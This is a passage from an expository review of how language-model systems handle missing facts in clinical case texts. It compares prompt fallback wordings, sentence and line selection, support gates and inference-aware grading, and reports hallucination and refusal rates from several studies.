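| Not relevant | The fact doesn't matter | He has no allergy |

"Not mentioned" is the safest of the five for questions about a case text because it is the only one a reader can check from the text alone. "Unknown" is a stronger claim than the text supports, since the man himself may know the answer.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or a model requests findings one at a time from a "gatekeeper" model that holds the case file. In early trials, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the published case lacked a result. This unexpectedly acted as a clue that the request wouldn't lead to the diagnosis, and it discouraged other valid lines of reasoning.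 The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent realistic results that fitted the case. Inventing results for a real patient would be unacceptable, but a clinician who reads "not available" could similarly conclude that the test wasn't worth doing.

"I am not sure" and "I don't know" suit a simulated patient, who can't plausibly say that his case text has a gap. The patient prompt in *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) also requires the model to express uncertainty when it has no relevant information. But these replies are ambiguous. *ProMed* forbids its simulated patient to hint that its answers come from a record, so "I don't know" can mean either that the patient has no idea or that the facts don't cover the question. The facial-pain prompt even suggests "I'm not sure" as an occasional hesitation to make the patient more lifelike. A clinician asking about a real record needs to know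 which meaning applies.

Some systems respond to missing information with a clinical finding. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), one model reports test results to another and is prompted to answer "NORMAL READINGS" if the requested result is not in its data. Asked for the pneumonia patient's kidney function, such a model would report it as normal, although the case text contains no kidney test. The simulated patient in *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) gives an "uncertain, unavailable, or negative response" when the record lacks the information. This is meant to avoid generating a new fact, but a negative response is a new fact if nobody asked the patient. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a simulated clinic for testing models, fills in missing vital signs with fixed values and some missing allergy and medication fields with default entries. Such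 defaults keep an exercise moving, but in a system that answers questions about real patients, they would produce unsupported answers even if the model followed its instructions.

Models have trouble distinguishing "no" from "not documented" even when the prompt includes both options. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) wrote three prompts for extracting the same 17 items from hospital discharge summaries, with each item to be marked "yes", "no" or "not documented". One prompt was continuous prose, another required supporting quotations first, and the third was a questionnaire. Two OpenAI models of different sizes ran all three prompts on the same 1,500 summaries. The median kappa between prompts was about 0.7 for both models. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The answers had mostly matched across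 prompts on whether a finding was present, but differed on whether the summary ruled it out or didn't mention it.

Rewording can reduce such differences. Before the main comparison, the questionnaire had produced different answers from the other two prompts on several items, such as "no" where they produced "not documented". An automated rewrite of the questionnaire cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75 on the notes used for the rewriting. Murin had no human answers to compare with, so the prompts may have come to agree without becoming more accurate. The result still suggests that a prompt should explicitly define the difference between "no" and "not mentioned".

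"Not relevant" is the riskiest wording because it is a clinical judgement, and a model that finds no allergy history in a case text has no basis for making one. *KlinikeBench* gives a similar reply, that the study is "not indicated", for two of its 132 prepared test results, but its case material was written in advance and could include such a judgement. A penicillin allergy is relevant for a man on ceftriaxone, and a hurried reader could take "not relevant" to mean that he has none.

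Giving the model separate replies for missing facts and stray questions is safer than giving it one reply that covers both. Prinz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endodontic diagnostics training in undergraduate dental education*, did this for simulated dental patients played by GPT-4-turbo. They instructed the model to reply "I am not sure" if a question concerned the case but the information was missing, and to steer the student back to the exercise if the question fell outside the case.

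In the pneumonia prompt, the allergy question gets "Not mentioned in the case text", while a question about the usual starting dose of metformin gets "Outside the scope of this case". The second reply makes no claim about the patient. A question like "Should he have had a CT scan?" falls in between, because it is about this patient but asks for an opinion that no case text can settle. Whoever writes the prompt has to decide how the model should handle such questions.

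### Simulated patients before and after fallback wordings

Holderried and colleagues' study shows what can happen without a fallback. As printed, their prompt told GPT-3.5 to answer briefly from the case information, but gave it no phrase to use when a fact was missing. Twenty-eight students, nearly all studying medicine, questioned the simulated patient in German. One researcher rated the 826 exchanges and discussed doubtful ones with a colleague.

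When the script explicitly covered a question, the model almost always used it, and only 6 of about 500 answers were fictitious. The script did not cover 195 of the questions, and the model invented information in 110 of those answers (56%). When asked about recent holidays, for example, the patient said he hadn't travelled because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the other answers to these questions drew on something stated or implied elsewhere in the script.

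The model's invented answers were usually plausible, but the researchers rated 11 of 140 (8%) as implausible, compared with 2 of 578 answers (0.3%) based on explicit information in the script. Many of the implausible answers were what a patient might say to please a doctor. For example, the patient in the script had been overweight for years and had failed at several diets, but the model had him describe his eating as quite balanced.

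Holderried and colleagues responded by improving the script. Of the questions it had covered poorly or not at all, they judged that 86 called for more detail on an existing item and another 60 called for a new item, such as diet, exercise or foreign travel. This works well for a fictitious patient, because the case's author can invent the missing details, but a real patient's details have to be obtained by asking. In their GPT-4 follow-up, *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking*, they again compared answers with the script, this time for the first 20% of conversations.

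Prinz and colleagues instructed their model to say "I am not sure" when information was missing, and they reported that newer GPT models followed such instructions much more closely than GPT-3.5 had. They evaluated the system with student questionnaires, and 59 of the 72 students who completed the second one agreed that the model could answer all the questions needed to solve the case. That is encouraging for a teaching tool, but it can't show whether the model said "I am not sure" only when the information was missing.

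### Two teaching studies with GPT-4o

The figures that best support this view come from the neurology and perioperative studies, in which people compared every answer with the case.

| | Neurology | Perioperative care |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3 published case reports, condensed by a model | 5 new cases, drafted by a model and edited by people |
| Who asked | 2 neurology fellows | 4 trainee anaesthetists |
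| Who rated | 1 neurologist | 2 of the people who had prepared the cases |
| Questions | 210 | 547 |
| Judged appropriate | 206 (98.1%) | 543 (99.3%) |
| Judged inappropriate | 4 refusals | 4 refusals |
| Answers with added material | 26 (12.4%) | 79 (14.4%) |

Gao and colleagues chose their three neurology reports at random. The diagnoses were rare and difficult, and one was Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease that began with nerve damage in the limbs. The fellows had not seen the reports or the condensed versions, and they asked whatever they would ask about a real patient until they could reach a diagnosis and a plan.

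The neurologist then checked whether the model was right to decline when it did, whether its answers matched the case, and whether anything it added was medically plausible. An answer counted as appropriate if it passed the checks that applied to it. The 98.1% is therefore the share of answers that were acceptable for teaching, including any that added plausible details missing from the condensed text.

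The neurologist judged 24 of the model's 28 refusals correct. To prevent the other four, the researchers added the missing results to the condensed reports. This fits the view that a model told clearly when to decline will do so, and that the remaining errors come largely from the text it was given.

Trewren and colleagues report that in the four failures in the perioperative study, the model said information was unavailable when the case description contained it. The questions were about an electrocardiogram, ketone levels, the patient's height and weight, and injuries other than the one that needed surgery. Supporters of instructions to decline prefer such wrongful refusals to invented answers, but refusals can also cause harm. High ketones can signal a dangerous complication of diabetes, and a clinician who trusted the model's reply might overlook a result that was in the record.

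Two raters, an intensive care trainee and a medical education consultant, assessed each answer independently. They defined a hallucination as an unfounded fabrication or a factual error, not counting medically reasonable additions, and found none in 547 answers. The study is a poor test of a strict instruction to decline because its prompt encouraged the model to invent harmless details in the patient's history. Whether invention that the user wants should count as hallucination is a separate dispute.

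The zero is also an imprecise estimate. Trewren and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of an event that never occurred is hard to estimate. If the 547 answers were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. But four people asked about the same five cases, so the answers weren't independent and the uncertainty is larger.

The share of answers with added material fits this view less well. It was 16% for GPT-3.5 in Holderried and colleagues' study, 12% in the neurology study and 14% in the perioperative one. The studies used different models, questions and definitions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the models that readily declined added much less than the one without fallback wording.

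The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Trewren and colleagues call for more varied cases and a blinded review. Their raters had prepared the cases, so they knew the material well but were judging their own project. Gao and colleagues note that both of their fellows had trained in Australia, that the same question can get a different answer on another attempt, and that companies change their models over time. They had also set no threshold for success in advance. Three researchers worked on both studies, including the neurologist who rated the neurology answers, so the second result is not fully independent support for the first.

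Both studies tested teaching uses, and Trewren and colleagues write that clinical uses need different prompts, checks and benchmarks. Maaz and colleagues say their advice on prompts still needs empirical validation, and they tell users to verify the output however good the prompt is. Neither teaching study put the same questions to GPT-4o under a different prompt, so neither could measure how much the instructions contributed to the high scores.

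## The case for restricting what the model can write

A model told not to invent facts can still do so. It might follow the instruction in 99 answers but invent an insulin dose in the hundredth, and the prompt can't stop that answer from reaching the reader. People who favour restriction therefore want software that either prevents the model from writing the invented dose or catches it before anyone reads it. If a reply can contain only sentences from the case text, the model can't add a new fact about the patient, even if it doesn't notice that information is missing or has learned to guess.

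### When prompt rules left too much risk

Chen, Wu and colleagues, who developed a nursing system at three hospitals in Taiwan, came to favor restricting what the model can write for one kind of data. Their system, described in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026), used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft the notes that nurses pass on at the end of a shift. Each part of the note had its own prompt, and several prompts included fallback wording such as "No surgical records available."

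In early tests, the team asked the model to arrange each patient's vital signs in order, but it sometimes added an average body temperature that was not in the record. They reworded the prompts to forbid new values and inferences, and required a nurse to check and confirm every note. They still judged the risk clinically unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They kept it for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

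A model could calculate an average temperature from real readings, so it is a milder error than an invented allergy, but a nurse could easily mistake it for a measurement. Chen and colleagues' decision shows that they would accept little risk, but they don't report how often such values appeared before or after they changed the prompts, so we don't know how often the prompt rules failed. Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, but the logs don't show how many of those edits corrected errors.

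Displaying the values worked because the hospitals already stored them in separate database fields. But a case text is continuous prose, so software can't simply look up the answer to a question.

### Returning line numbers

Line selection applies the same idea to prose. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, describe a version for clinical guidelines. Once the system has the right guideline, it works in three steps:

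1. Software numbers the lines of the text.
2. The model reads the numbered text and the question, and ends its reply with the numbers of the relevant lines.
3. Software looks up those numbers and prints the matching lines as the answer.

The reader never sees the model's own words, so the model can choose the wrong line but can't change a dose or add a finding.

The invented pneumonia case would have three numbered lines:

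> 1. A 62-year-old man with type 2 diabetes, on metformin, has had fever and cough for two days.
> 2. The chest X-ray shows right lower lobe consolidation.
> 3. He receives ceftriaxone and azithromycin and goes home on day 4.

| Question | Best selection | What the reader gets | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the chest X-ray show? | 2 | The finding, without an invented effusion | Nothing |
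| Was he treated for pneumonia? | 1, 2, 3 | The whole case text | The answer "yes" |
| Is he allergic to penicillin? | None | An empty reply | A message that the text doesn't say |
| What insulin dose did he go home on? | 1 | The line about metformin | A warning that the text doesn't mention insulin |

Line selection fully answers the first question. For the pneumonia question, it returns only the evidence, and the reader has to draw the conclusion. The evidence alone may be enough for a doctor but not for a patient.

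The allergy question needs an extra rule, such as having the model return 0 and the software print "No line of the case text answers this." In their prompt, Ive and colleagues gave the model no such option and told it to include a line when unsure. With that prompt, a model might return line 3 because ceftriaxone is related to penicillin. The reader would see an accurate sentence and might wrongly conclude that the man has no allergy. The model still has to recognize that the case text doesn't answer the question, but if it fails, it returns an irrelevant line instead of an invented fact.

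Accurate lines can also mislead when the model leaves out their context. Suppose a longer record lists a penicillin allergy on one line and reports 40 lines later that testing ruled it out. An answer that prints only the first line copies the record exactly but wrongly implies that the patient is allergic. Line selection therefore depends on recall, the share of the relevant material that the system finds.

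### How line selection performed on guidelines

Ive and colleagues tested line selection on three sets of questions. Clinicians wrote 96 questions about acute care guidelines from University College London Hospital (UCLH), which average 746 words, and 50 about longer guidelines, mostly on cancer care, from an NHS trust in Somerset. A model generated another 500 questions, which experts reviewed, from guidelines by NICE, England's national body for clinical recommendations. The NICE guidelines average more than 5,000 words.

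The researchers compared line selection with three other methods. In verbatim copying, they asked the model to reproduce the relevant sentences exactly. In drafting, one model call drafted an answer from memory, and a second picked guideline sentences that supported, corrected or added to it. In the "safety" method, they asked the model for the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and included anything critical to safety.

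The main measure was recall, the share of medical terms in a reference answer that also appeared in the system's answer. The table gives recall, with the average answer length in brackets. The UCLH and Somerset results are for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and the NICE results are for GPT-5-mini.

| Method | UCLH | Somerset | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line selection | 95% (109 words) | 55% (147 words) | 94% (441 words) |
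| Verbatim copying | 85% (45 words) | 52% (41 words) | 92% (69 words) |
| Drafting | 88% (118 words) | 62% (223 words) | 97% (193 words) |
| Safety | 82% (45 words) | 50% (35 words) | 96% (91 words) |

Line selection had the highest recall on the short UCLH guidelines, and drafting had the highest on the long ones. Ive and colleagues suggest that a draft helps the model find the relevant passage in a long document. A short case text is closer in length to the UCLH guidelines, which favours line selection. The low figures for Somerset are probably due in part to the reference answers, which clinicians wrote in their own words. The UCLH reference answers were lines from the guidelines, which gave an advantage to any method that returns lines.

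The line-selection prompt asked for as many relevant lines as possible, while the copying prompt asked for the fewest that would fully answer the question, so some of the ten-point difference on the UCLH guidelines may come from the request for more text rather than the use of line numbers. The line-selection answers also contained more unnecessary material. Only 54% of their words matched the reference answers, compared with 79% for copying. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5-mini returned an average of 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. A system could reach perfect recall on a three-sentence case text by printing the whole text every time.

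Three clinicians also rated the UCLH answers from two of the methods. They judged 62.5% of the line-selection answers "just right" and found no major omissions, though 29% contained something unnecessary. The safety method, which asked for the shortest safe answer, had major omissions in 16.7% of its answers. When asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, it left out the cardiology follow-up and the drug that protects the stomach during treatment.

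Software that selects lines from a guideline can't invent a new one, because it prints only lines that already exist. This argument is sound, but Ive and colleagues did not measure how often any method invented something, or test a model that answered from the guideline in its own words. Their experiment shows the restriction's drawbacks in length and completeness. It used no patient cases, and it began with a model choosing one guideline from a list. A system that already has the whole case text would not need that step, so it would avoid one source of error.

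### Choosing sentences from patient notes

Finding the right lines may be harder in patient notes than in guidelines. A guideline usually has a section for each clinical decision, but the reason for a patient's operation may be spread over several entries. The closest test comes from ArchEHR-QA, a yearly competition in which teams answer patients' questions using hospital notes that Soni and Demner-Fushman collected. One part of the 2026 competition asked teams to pick the smallest set of numbered sentences from the notes needed to answer each question.

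Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, had several models return only sentence numbers, and their software discarded any number that was not in the note. On the 20 practice cases, when they kept only the sentences that most model runs had chosen, precision, the share of chosen sentences that were correct, was 73%, but recall, the share of needed sentences that were found, was only 42%. Keeping every sentence that any run had chosen raised recall to 64% and lowered precision to 65%. With further processing, recall reached 81% and precision dropped to 55%.

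Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, used a form of drafting in which models wrote possible answers from the note and then judged which sentences those answers depended on. On the 47 test cases, the system found 67% of the essential sentences, with 59% precision. Its combined score for precision and recall was 62.9, compared with 61.9 for Irankhah and Fodeh's system, so drafting had no obvious advantage here.

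These figures aren't directly comparable with the 95% for the UCLH guidelines, because the competition counted whole sentences and rewarded short selections. Still, a system that misses a third of the essential sentences could easily leave out the one that changes the answer. The reader would have no warning, because everything on the screen would be accurate. When the case text is short, software could reduce this risk by highlighting the chosen lines within the full text, so the reader can also see what the model left out.

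### Filling a template with copied sentences

Sentences copied from a patient's notes often read badly as answers. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, tried to fix this by separating the answer's wording from its facts. A model first marked the relevant sentences in the notes. It then drafted a template for the question, and software inserted the marked sentences word for word. If the result exceeded the competition's 75-word limit, the model rewrote it to shorten it.

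The system scored 42.0%, compared with 30.7% for the organisers' own system, which used a larger model. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports that 29 teams took part. The score combines how well a system chose its evidence with how similar its answer was to a clinician's, so it doesn't show how many answers contained invented information.

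The paper's own example shows how a template can make an accurate sentence misleading. The question was about emergency surgery for a ruptured aorta, the body's main artery. The model's template began, "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:". The software then inserted three sentences from the record, the last of which said that the wound was healing well. That was accurate, but the wound resulted from the surgery, so its healing could not have been a reason to operate. The shortened version moved this sentence to a "see also" reference but reworded one of the other two, so the answer was no longer verbatim.

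Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the template can contain errors because a model writes it, and that the word limit often forced a rewrite. In the pneumonia case, a model could invent the name of the bacterium by writing "He was treated for pneumococcal pneumonia, as these findings show" and then quoting lines 2 and 3 exactly. A fixed introduction written by a person, such as "The case text says", would avoid this, but it would bring back the awkwardness that the template was meant to remove.

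*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) applies the method to research papers and describes it as hallucination-free. A small model trained to pick out the relevant passages recovered 45% of the words it should have found, so an answer free of invented sentences may still be seriously incomplete.

### Checking extracted findings against the note

Another approach lets the model write and then checks its output against the source. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) did this with notes that medical students wrote in a US licensing exam. For each case, the model received a list of features a good note should mention, such as pain in the upper abdomen, and had to find the words that expressed each one.

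The researchers trained the model, Mistral Nemo, in two phases. It first learned the task from notes in which experts had marked the features. The second phase penalised missed features and wrong extractions made with high confidence. When the model was in use, a "matching gate" searched the note for each extraction and rejected any it couldn't find. The gate allowed for misspellings and for findings spread over several phrases.

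On 1,839 test notes containing 20,360 features, the untrained model hallucinated 3,081 features and missed 6,376. After both phases, it hallucinated 311 and missed 708. Unlike the methods that selected sentences, this one reduced both kinds of error.

The improvement came from training rather than from the gate, which the researchers also applied to the untrained model. Most of the gain came from the first phase of training. A version trained on only 100 notes, without the confidence penalties, had already cut the hallucinated features to 465 and the missed ones to 957.

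The 3,081 errors that remained despite the gate also show the limits of checking whether words appear in a text. Abumelha and colleagues counted an extraction as hallucinated if it didn't match what the experts had marked. For the feature "no relief with asthma inhaler", the model extracted "Tylenol did not help". A student may well have written those words, but Tylenol is a painkiller, not an asthma inhaler. Some other extractions counted as hallucinations were correct. In one note, the model found "denies dyspnea" where the experts had marked only "negative shortness of breath", which means the same thing.

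The method needs a list of features in advance, so it suits chart abstraction better than open-ended questions. A registry that always records penicillin allergy, for example, could train a model to look for it and use software to confirm the supporting words. A clinician who asks about something not on the list would need a different system.

### Blocking answers that look unsupported

A more general gate estimates how well supported an answer is and withholds it if the estimate is too low. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined such a gate with an instruction to abstain. The gate works outside the model and uses three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

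- A is the level of agreement among three separate answers to the same question.
- P is the overlap in wording between the original answer and the answer to a rephrased question.
- C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text.

The gate combines them into a support deficit,

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models, each under four conditions, on 50 general questions written for the test. Ten had an answer in the supplied text. The models should have abstained on the other 40 because the answer was missing, the sources conflicted, the text was on the right topic but incomplete, or the prompt pressed for a confident reply to an unanswerable question. The table gives the hallucination rate followed by the abstention rate, so a perfect system would score 0% and 80%.

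| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38%, 42% | 30%, 50% | 50%, 30% |
| Instruction only | 0%, 82% | 0%, 82% | 6%, 76% |
| Gate only | 20%, 60% | 18%, 62% | 24%, 56% |
| Both | 0%, 82% | 0%, 82% | 4%, 78% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither mechanism is sufficient alone, but the table gives more support to the instruction. The instruction alone eliminated hallucinations in two models. In GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate reduced them from three to two. However, the instruction also led both GPT-4o models to wrongly refuse one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate alone refused none. With ten questions of each kind, a single answer changes a rate by ten percentage points.

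The gate did worst when two sources disagreed. Used alone, it let through 7 of 10 wrong answers from each of the GPT-4o models, because the models picked one source and consistently gave its answer. Patient records often contain such conflicts, such as differing drug lists.

The best evidence for the gate comes from a second test, in which the models received 100 questions without any text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained as instructed on only 62 questions, while the gate blocked all 100 of its answers. A gate could therefore protect against a model that follows instructions poorly. But this test favours the gate, since C is always zero when there is no text. The combined system also needs about 22 model calls per question.

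A more basic problem is that the gate cannot distinguish a sound clinical inference from a confident guess. Suppose the model always replies, "No, he has no known drug allergies." The three answers agree, so A is 1, and none of the content words are in the case text, so C is 0. The gate blocks the answer only if P is below 0.35, which is unlikely for a stock phrase that the model repeats however the question is worded. If the model is asked about pneumonia and always replies, "Yes, he was treated for pneumonia," A is again 1. C is again 0 because neither "treated" nor "pneumonia" is in the case text, so the same threshold applies.

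## The case for allowing clinical inference

A doctor reading the invented case would accept "He was treated for pneumonia" and question "He has no known drug allergies", but a check that only compares wording can't distinguish between the two statements. People who favour allowing inference want a standard that can.

Supporters of clinical inference argue that doctors write for other doctors and leave out what a trained reader will supply. A doctor who has described the cough, the X-ray and the antibiotics does not need to add "pneumonia". A model allowed only to repeat the text will be least useful on the questions that take medical training to answer. Yet a grader who counts every claim missing from the text as a hallucination will score that model above one that interprets the case correctly. Developers select models partly by their scores, so this grading could discourage sound inference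 in later models.

Case texts often support conclusions that they do not state. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis in emergency patients, 57% of the diagnoses that the evidence supported did not appear word for word in the input, and every system found fewer of these than of the stated ones. However, a diagnosis that appeared only as a synonym also counted as unstated, so some of the 57% probably required only recognizing the synonym.

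### Grading the same notes by two standards

*Beyond Literal Summarization* comes from Augnito, a company that sells clinical documentation software. It is about SOAP notes, the standard clinical notes with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan. The model writes the note from a consultation transcript instead of answering questions about a case text, but a grader still has to decide whether each claim follows from the source.

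The researchers collected 100 anonymised transcripts from several specialties and had a model write a note for each. A model acting as judge then graded the claims by two standards. The strict standard flagged anything that nobody had directly stated in the conversation. The inference-aware standard also accepted:

- paraphrases and medical terms for what the patient said, including generic names for branded drugs
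- inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, including diagnoses
- goals that fit the treatment described
- stock summary phrases such as "hemodynamically stable", if they suit the overall picture

It still required the judge to flag contradictions, diagnoses nobody could infer from the symptoms, tests nobody mentioned, and specific drugs or doses with no basis in the conversation.

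The average hallucination rate was 35.2% under the strict standard and 9.1% under the inference-aware one. Human graders arrived at 10.4%.

The paper's sample consultation shows why the strict rate was so high. A man who took ibuprofen every day had burning pain in his upper stomach. The strict judge flagged "nausea without emesis" in the note because the man had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because he had used its brand name, Zestril. It also flagged peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never named but was plainly investigating. The most persuasive example is the note's plan to avoid penicillin when treating any infection with *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. The doctor had not said this, so the judge counted it as a hallucination. But it was a useful precaution, because penicillin had once given the man a rash and the usual treatment includes amoxicillin, a penicillin.

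The rates are weaker evidence. The paper doesn't say how many people did the human grading, and the researchers thank one doctor for checking the notes manually. Similar averages don't show that the judge and the human graders flagged the same claims. Permission to infer may also account for only part of the drop, because the researchers made other changes at the same time. They let the inference-aware judge look up terms in medical databases and check each claim against facts from all four parts of the note.

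Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, isolated the effect of the grading instructions in an audit of three AI scribes, programs that write clinical notes from consultations. They gave one model 1,295 suspected errors to review. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject every suspicion it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Their instructions covered more than inference, but the result shows that a change of grading standard can greatly change the error rate for the same notes. They conclude that neither standard is privileged. By the same reasoning, Augnito's lower figure doesn't show that its standard is right.

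Augnito's standard accepts some doubtful claims. The judge passed "Alert, in no acute distress" on the grounds that the man's vital signs were normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The paper also defends notes that include an order for HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, when the patient has classic symptoms but the doctor never mentioned the test. That conflicts with the paper's rule against unmentioned tests.

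A diagnosis interprets findings, so a reader with the same findings can often reach it. But an order is an event, and a reader can't tell from good practice alone whether this doctor placed it. Fox and colleagues found a more serious form of this problem in ten consultations that had no physical examination, where two of the scribes recorded the patient's account as examination findings.

### A ladder of support

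*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, from the documentation company Abridge, separates reasonable inferences from questionable ones, and both from claims that the conversation contradicts or never mentions. Abridge considers an inference reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently infer the same from the transcript alone. Its example is a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about metformin and HbA1c. Even that inference is uncertain, because doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome and may monitor HbA1c in those patients.

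The pneumonia case can be arranged in a similar way, with the best-supported claim at the top.

| Level of support | Claim about the man | If the prompt says when to decline | If the model can only select lines | If the standard allows inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim statement | The X-ray showed right lower lobe consolidation | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Paraphrase | He had been coughing for two days | Accepted | Reader sees the original line | Accepted |
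| Medical translation | He was pyrexial (had a fever) | Accepted | Reader sees the original line | Accepted |
| Inference nearly all clinicians would draw | He was treated for pneumonia | Accepted if the prompt lets medical knowledge interpret the text | Reader draws the conclusion | Accepted |
| Plausible guess | He has no penicillin allergy | Declined | No line answers it | Rejected |

As stated, all three views rule out the guess. They differ mainly on whether the model or the reader should make the inference about pneumonia, and on how certain it must be. Some graders, such as the one that checked ChatEHR's summaries, are stricter than all three.

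Even translating a patient's words into clinical terms can add information. The man with stomach pain said he had smoked for about fifteen years, but Augnito's sample note records "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and he never said how much he smoked. If he smoked a pack and a half a day, he would have 22.5 pack-years, which is above the 20 that US guidance uses in deciding who should be screened for lung cancer. The note could therefore lead to him missing a scan.

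*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler case. A psychiatrist asked a simulated patient about hearing voices, and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased with the translation, but the researchers worried that such a phrase could imply an assessment the clinician had not made in that form, or at all.

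### Hard cases

A model might infer that the man with pneumonia has no penicillin allergy because his doctors gave him ceftriaxone. Suppose that 10% of patients have a penicillin allergy on file, and that doctors are half as likely to give them ceftriaxone as other patients (both figures are invented). Among patients on ceftriaxone, the share with an allergy on file is then

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5%.

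The answer "no" would be right about 95% of the time. But it would be right 90% of the time without any case text, so the confidence comes mostly from how uncommon the allergy is and only slightly from the prescription. A later doctor might also rely on the answer when prescribing amoxicillin to one of the 1 in 20 patients for whom it is wrong.

Metformin raises a similar problem. Doctors avoid prescribing it in severe kidney disease, so a prescription is some evidence against severe disease. It does not support the claim that his kidney function is normal, because many people with moderately reduced function take the drug.

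When asked what caused the pneumonia, a model can infer from the two antibiotics that the patient's doctors treated it as bacterial. Doctors often start antibiotics before they know the cause, so saying that he had bacterial pneumonia would be a guess.

### Why the use decides what counts as an error

Trewren and colleagues' simulated patients invented details other than insulin doses. One patient with a fracture rated his pain 8 out of 10, although his case description gave no score. In a teaching exercise, an invented score makes the patient more lifelike, and a trainee can practise responding to it.

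In a real chart, the same pain score could lead a nurse to give a strong painkiller to someone who doesn't need it. Trewren and colleagues welcomed such additions in teaching but not in real charts. They point out that even an invented remark about diet and exercise could mislead staff who decide which patients need help getting fit for surgery.

The case description gives the pain score the same support in a classroom as in a clinic, but whether adding the score does harm depends on the setting, so support and harm need separate grades. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated errors in AI-written notes from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). Advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave scored 0, an unsupported history of osteoporosis scored 3, and a false statement that the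 patient had diabetes scored 4.

*MedVAL* (2025) instructs physicians to count an inconsistency as an error only if it affects clinical understanding, decisions or safety. It also lists suggesting a diagnosis or follow-up that is not in the input as a type of error. Augnito's judge accepted a suggestion to consider referring the man with stomach pain to a specialist, which his doctor had not mentioned. A physician following *MedVAL*'s instructions could count that suggestion as an error.

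A tool that helps a doctor think of possible diagnoses should go beyond the case text, while one that fills in a registry should stay much closer to it. But a suggestion meant to prompt further thought can end up in the patient's record.

### The reply from supporters of strict grounding

People who want strict grounding object that a wrong inference that fits the patient is harder to notice than a wildly wrong statement, because it reads like a recorded fact. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI-written summary of a simulated record that included a decision to increase a diabetes drug "due to worsening control". That is a common reason, but the record showed that the doctor had raised the metformin dose because the patient tolerated the lower one. The repeat HbA1c test had not yet been done. A clinician with only the summary would have no reason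 to doubt it, and might wrongly believe that the patient's diabetes was getting worse.

Inference also makes a note more like a description of the typical patient. In the trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, staff reported that the scribe favoured particular diagnoses and their usual features. One doctor said that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* warns that scribes may record plausible diagnoses and symptoms that nobody discussed.

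Clinicians catch only some errors when they review AI drafts. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that in a pilot at NYU Langone Health, residents changed less of the AI-written hospital summaries than of the physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

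These results justify caution about relying on review, but neither comes from comparing plausible inferences with other errors. Such inferences are probably harder to spot, but this remains largely unmeasured. The objection also leaves out the risk that, under strict grounding, a reader who gets only the findings will draw the wrong conclusion or none.

### Labelling an inference as an inference

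One compromise is to let the model infer but require it to say when it is doing so and to name the findings behind the inference, as the structured prompt for the pneumonia case does. The reader gets an answer and can check each finding. A grader can separately check whether the findings are in the text and whether the conclusion follows from them.

The label works only if the model can identify its own inferences. A model that writes "no signs of dehydration" as a stock phrase, as one did in the Kenyan clinics, probably won't label it as an inference. A label can also make a guess look credible, as in "No penicillin allergy (inferred from ceftriaxone)", although it at least shows how weak the reason is.

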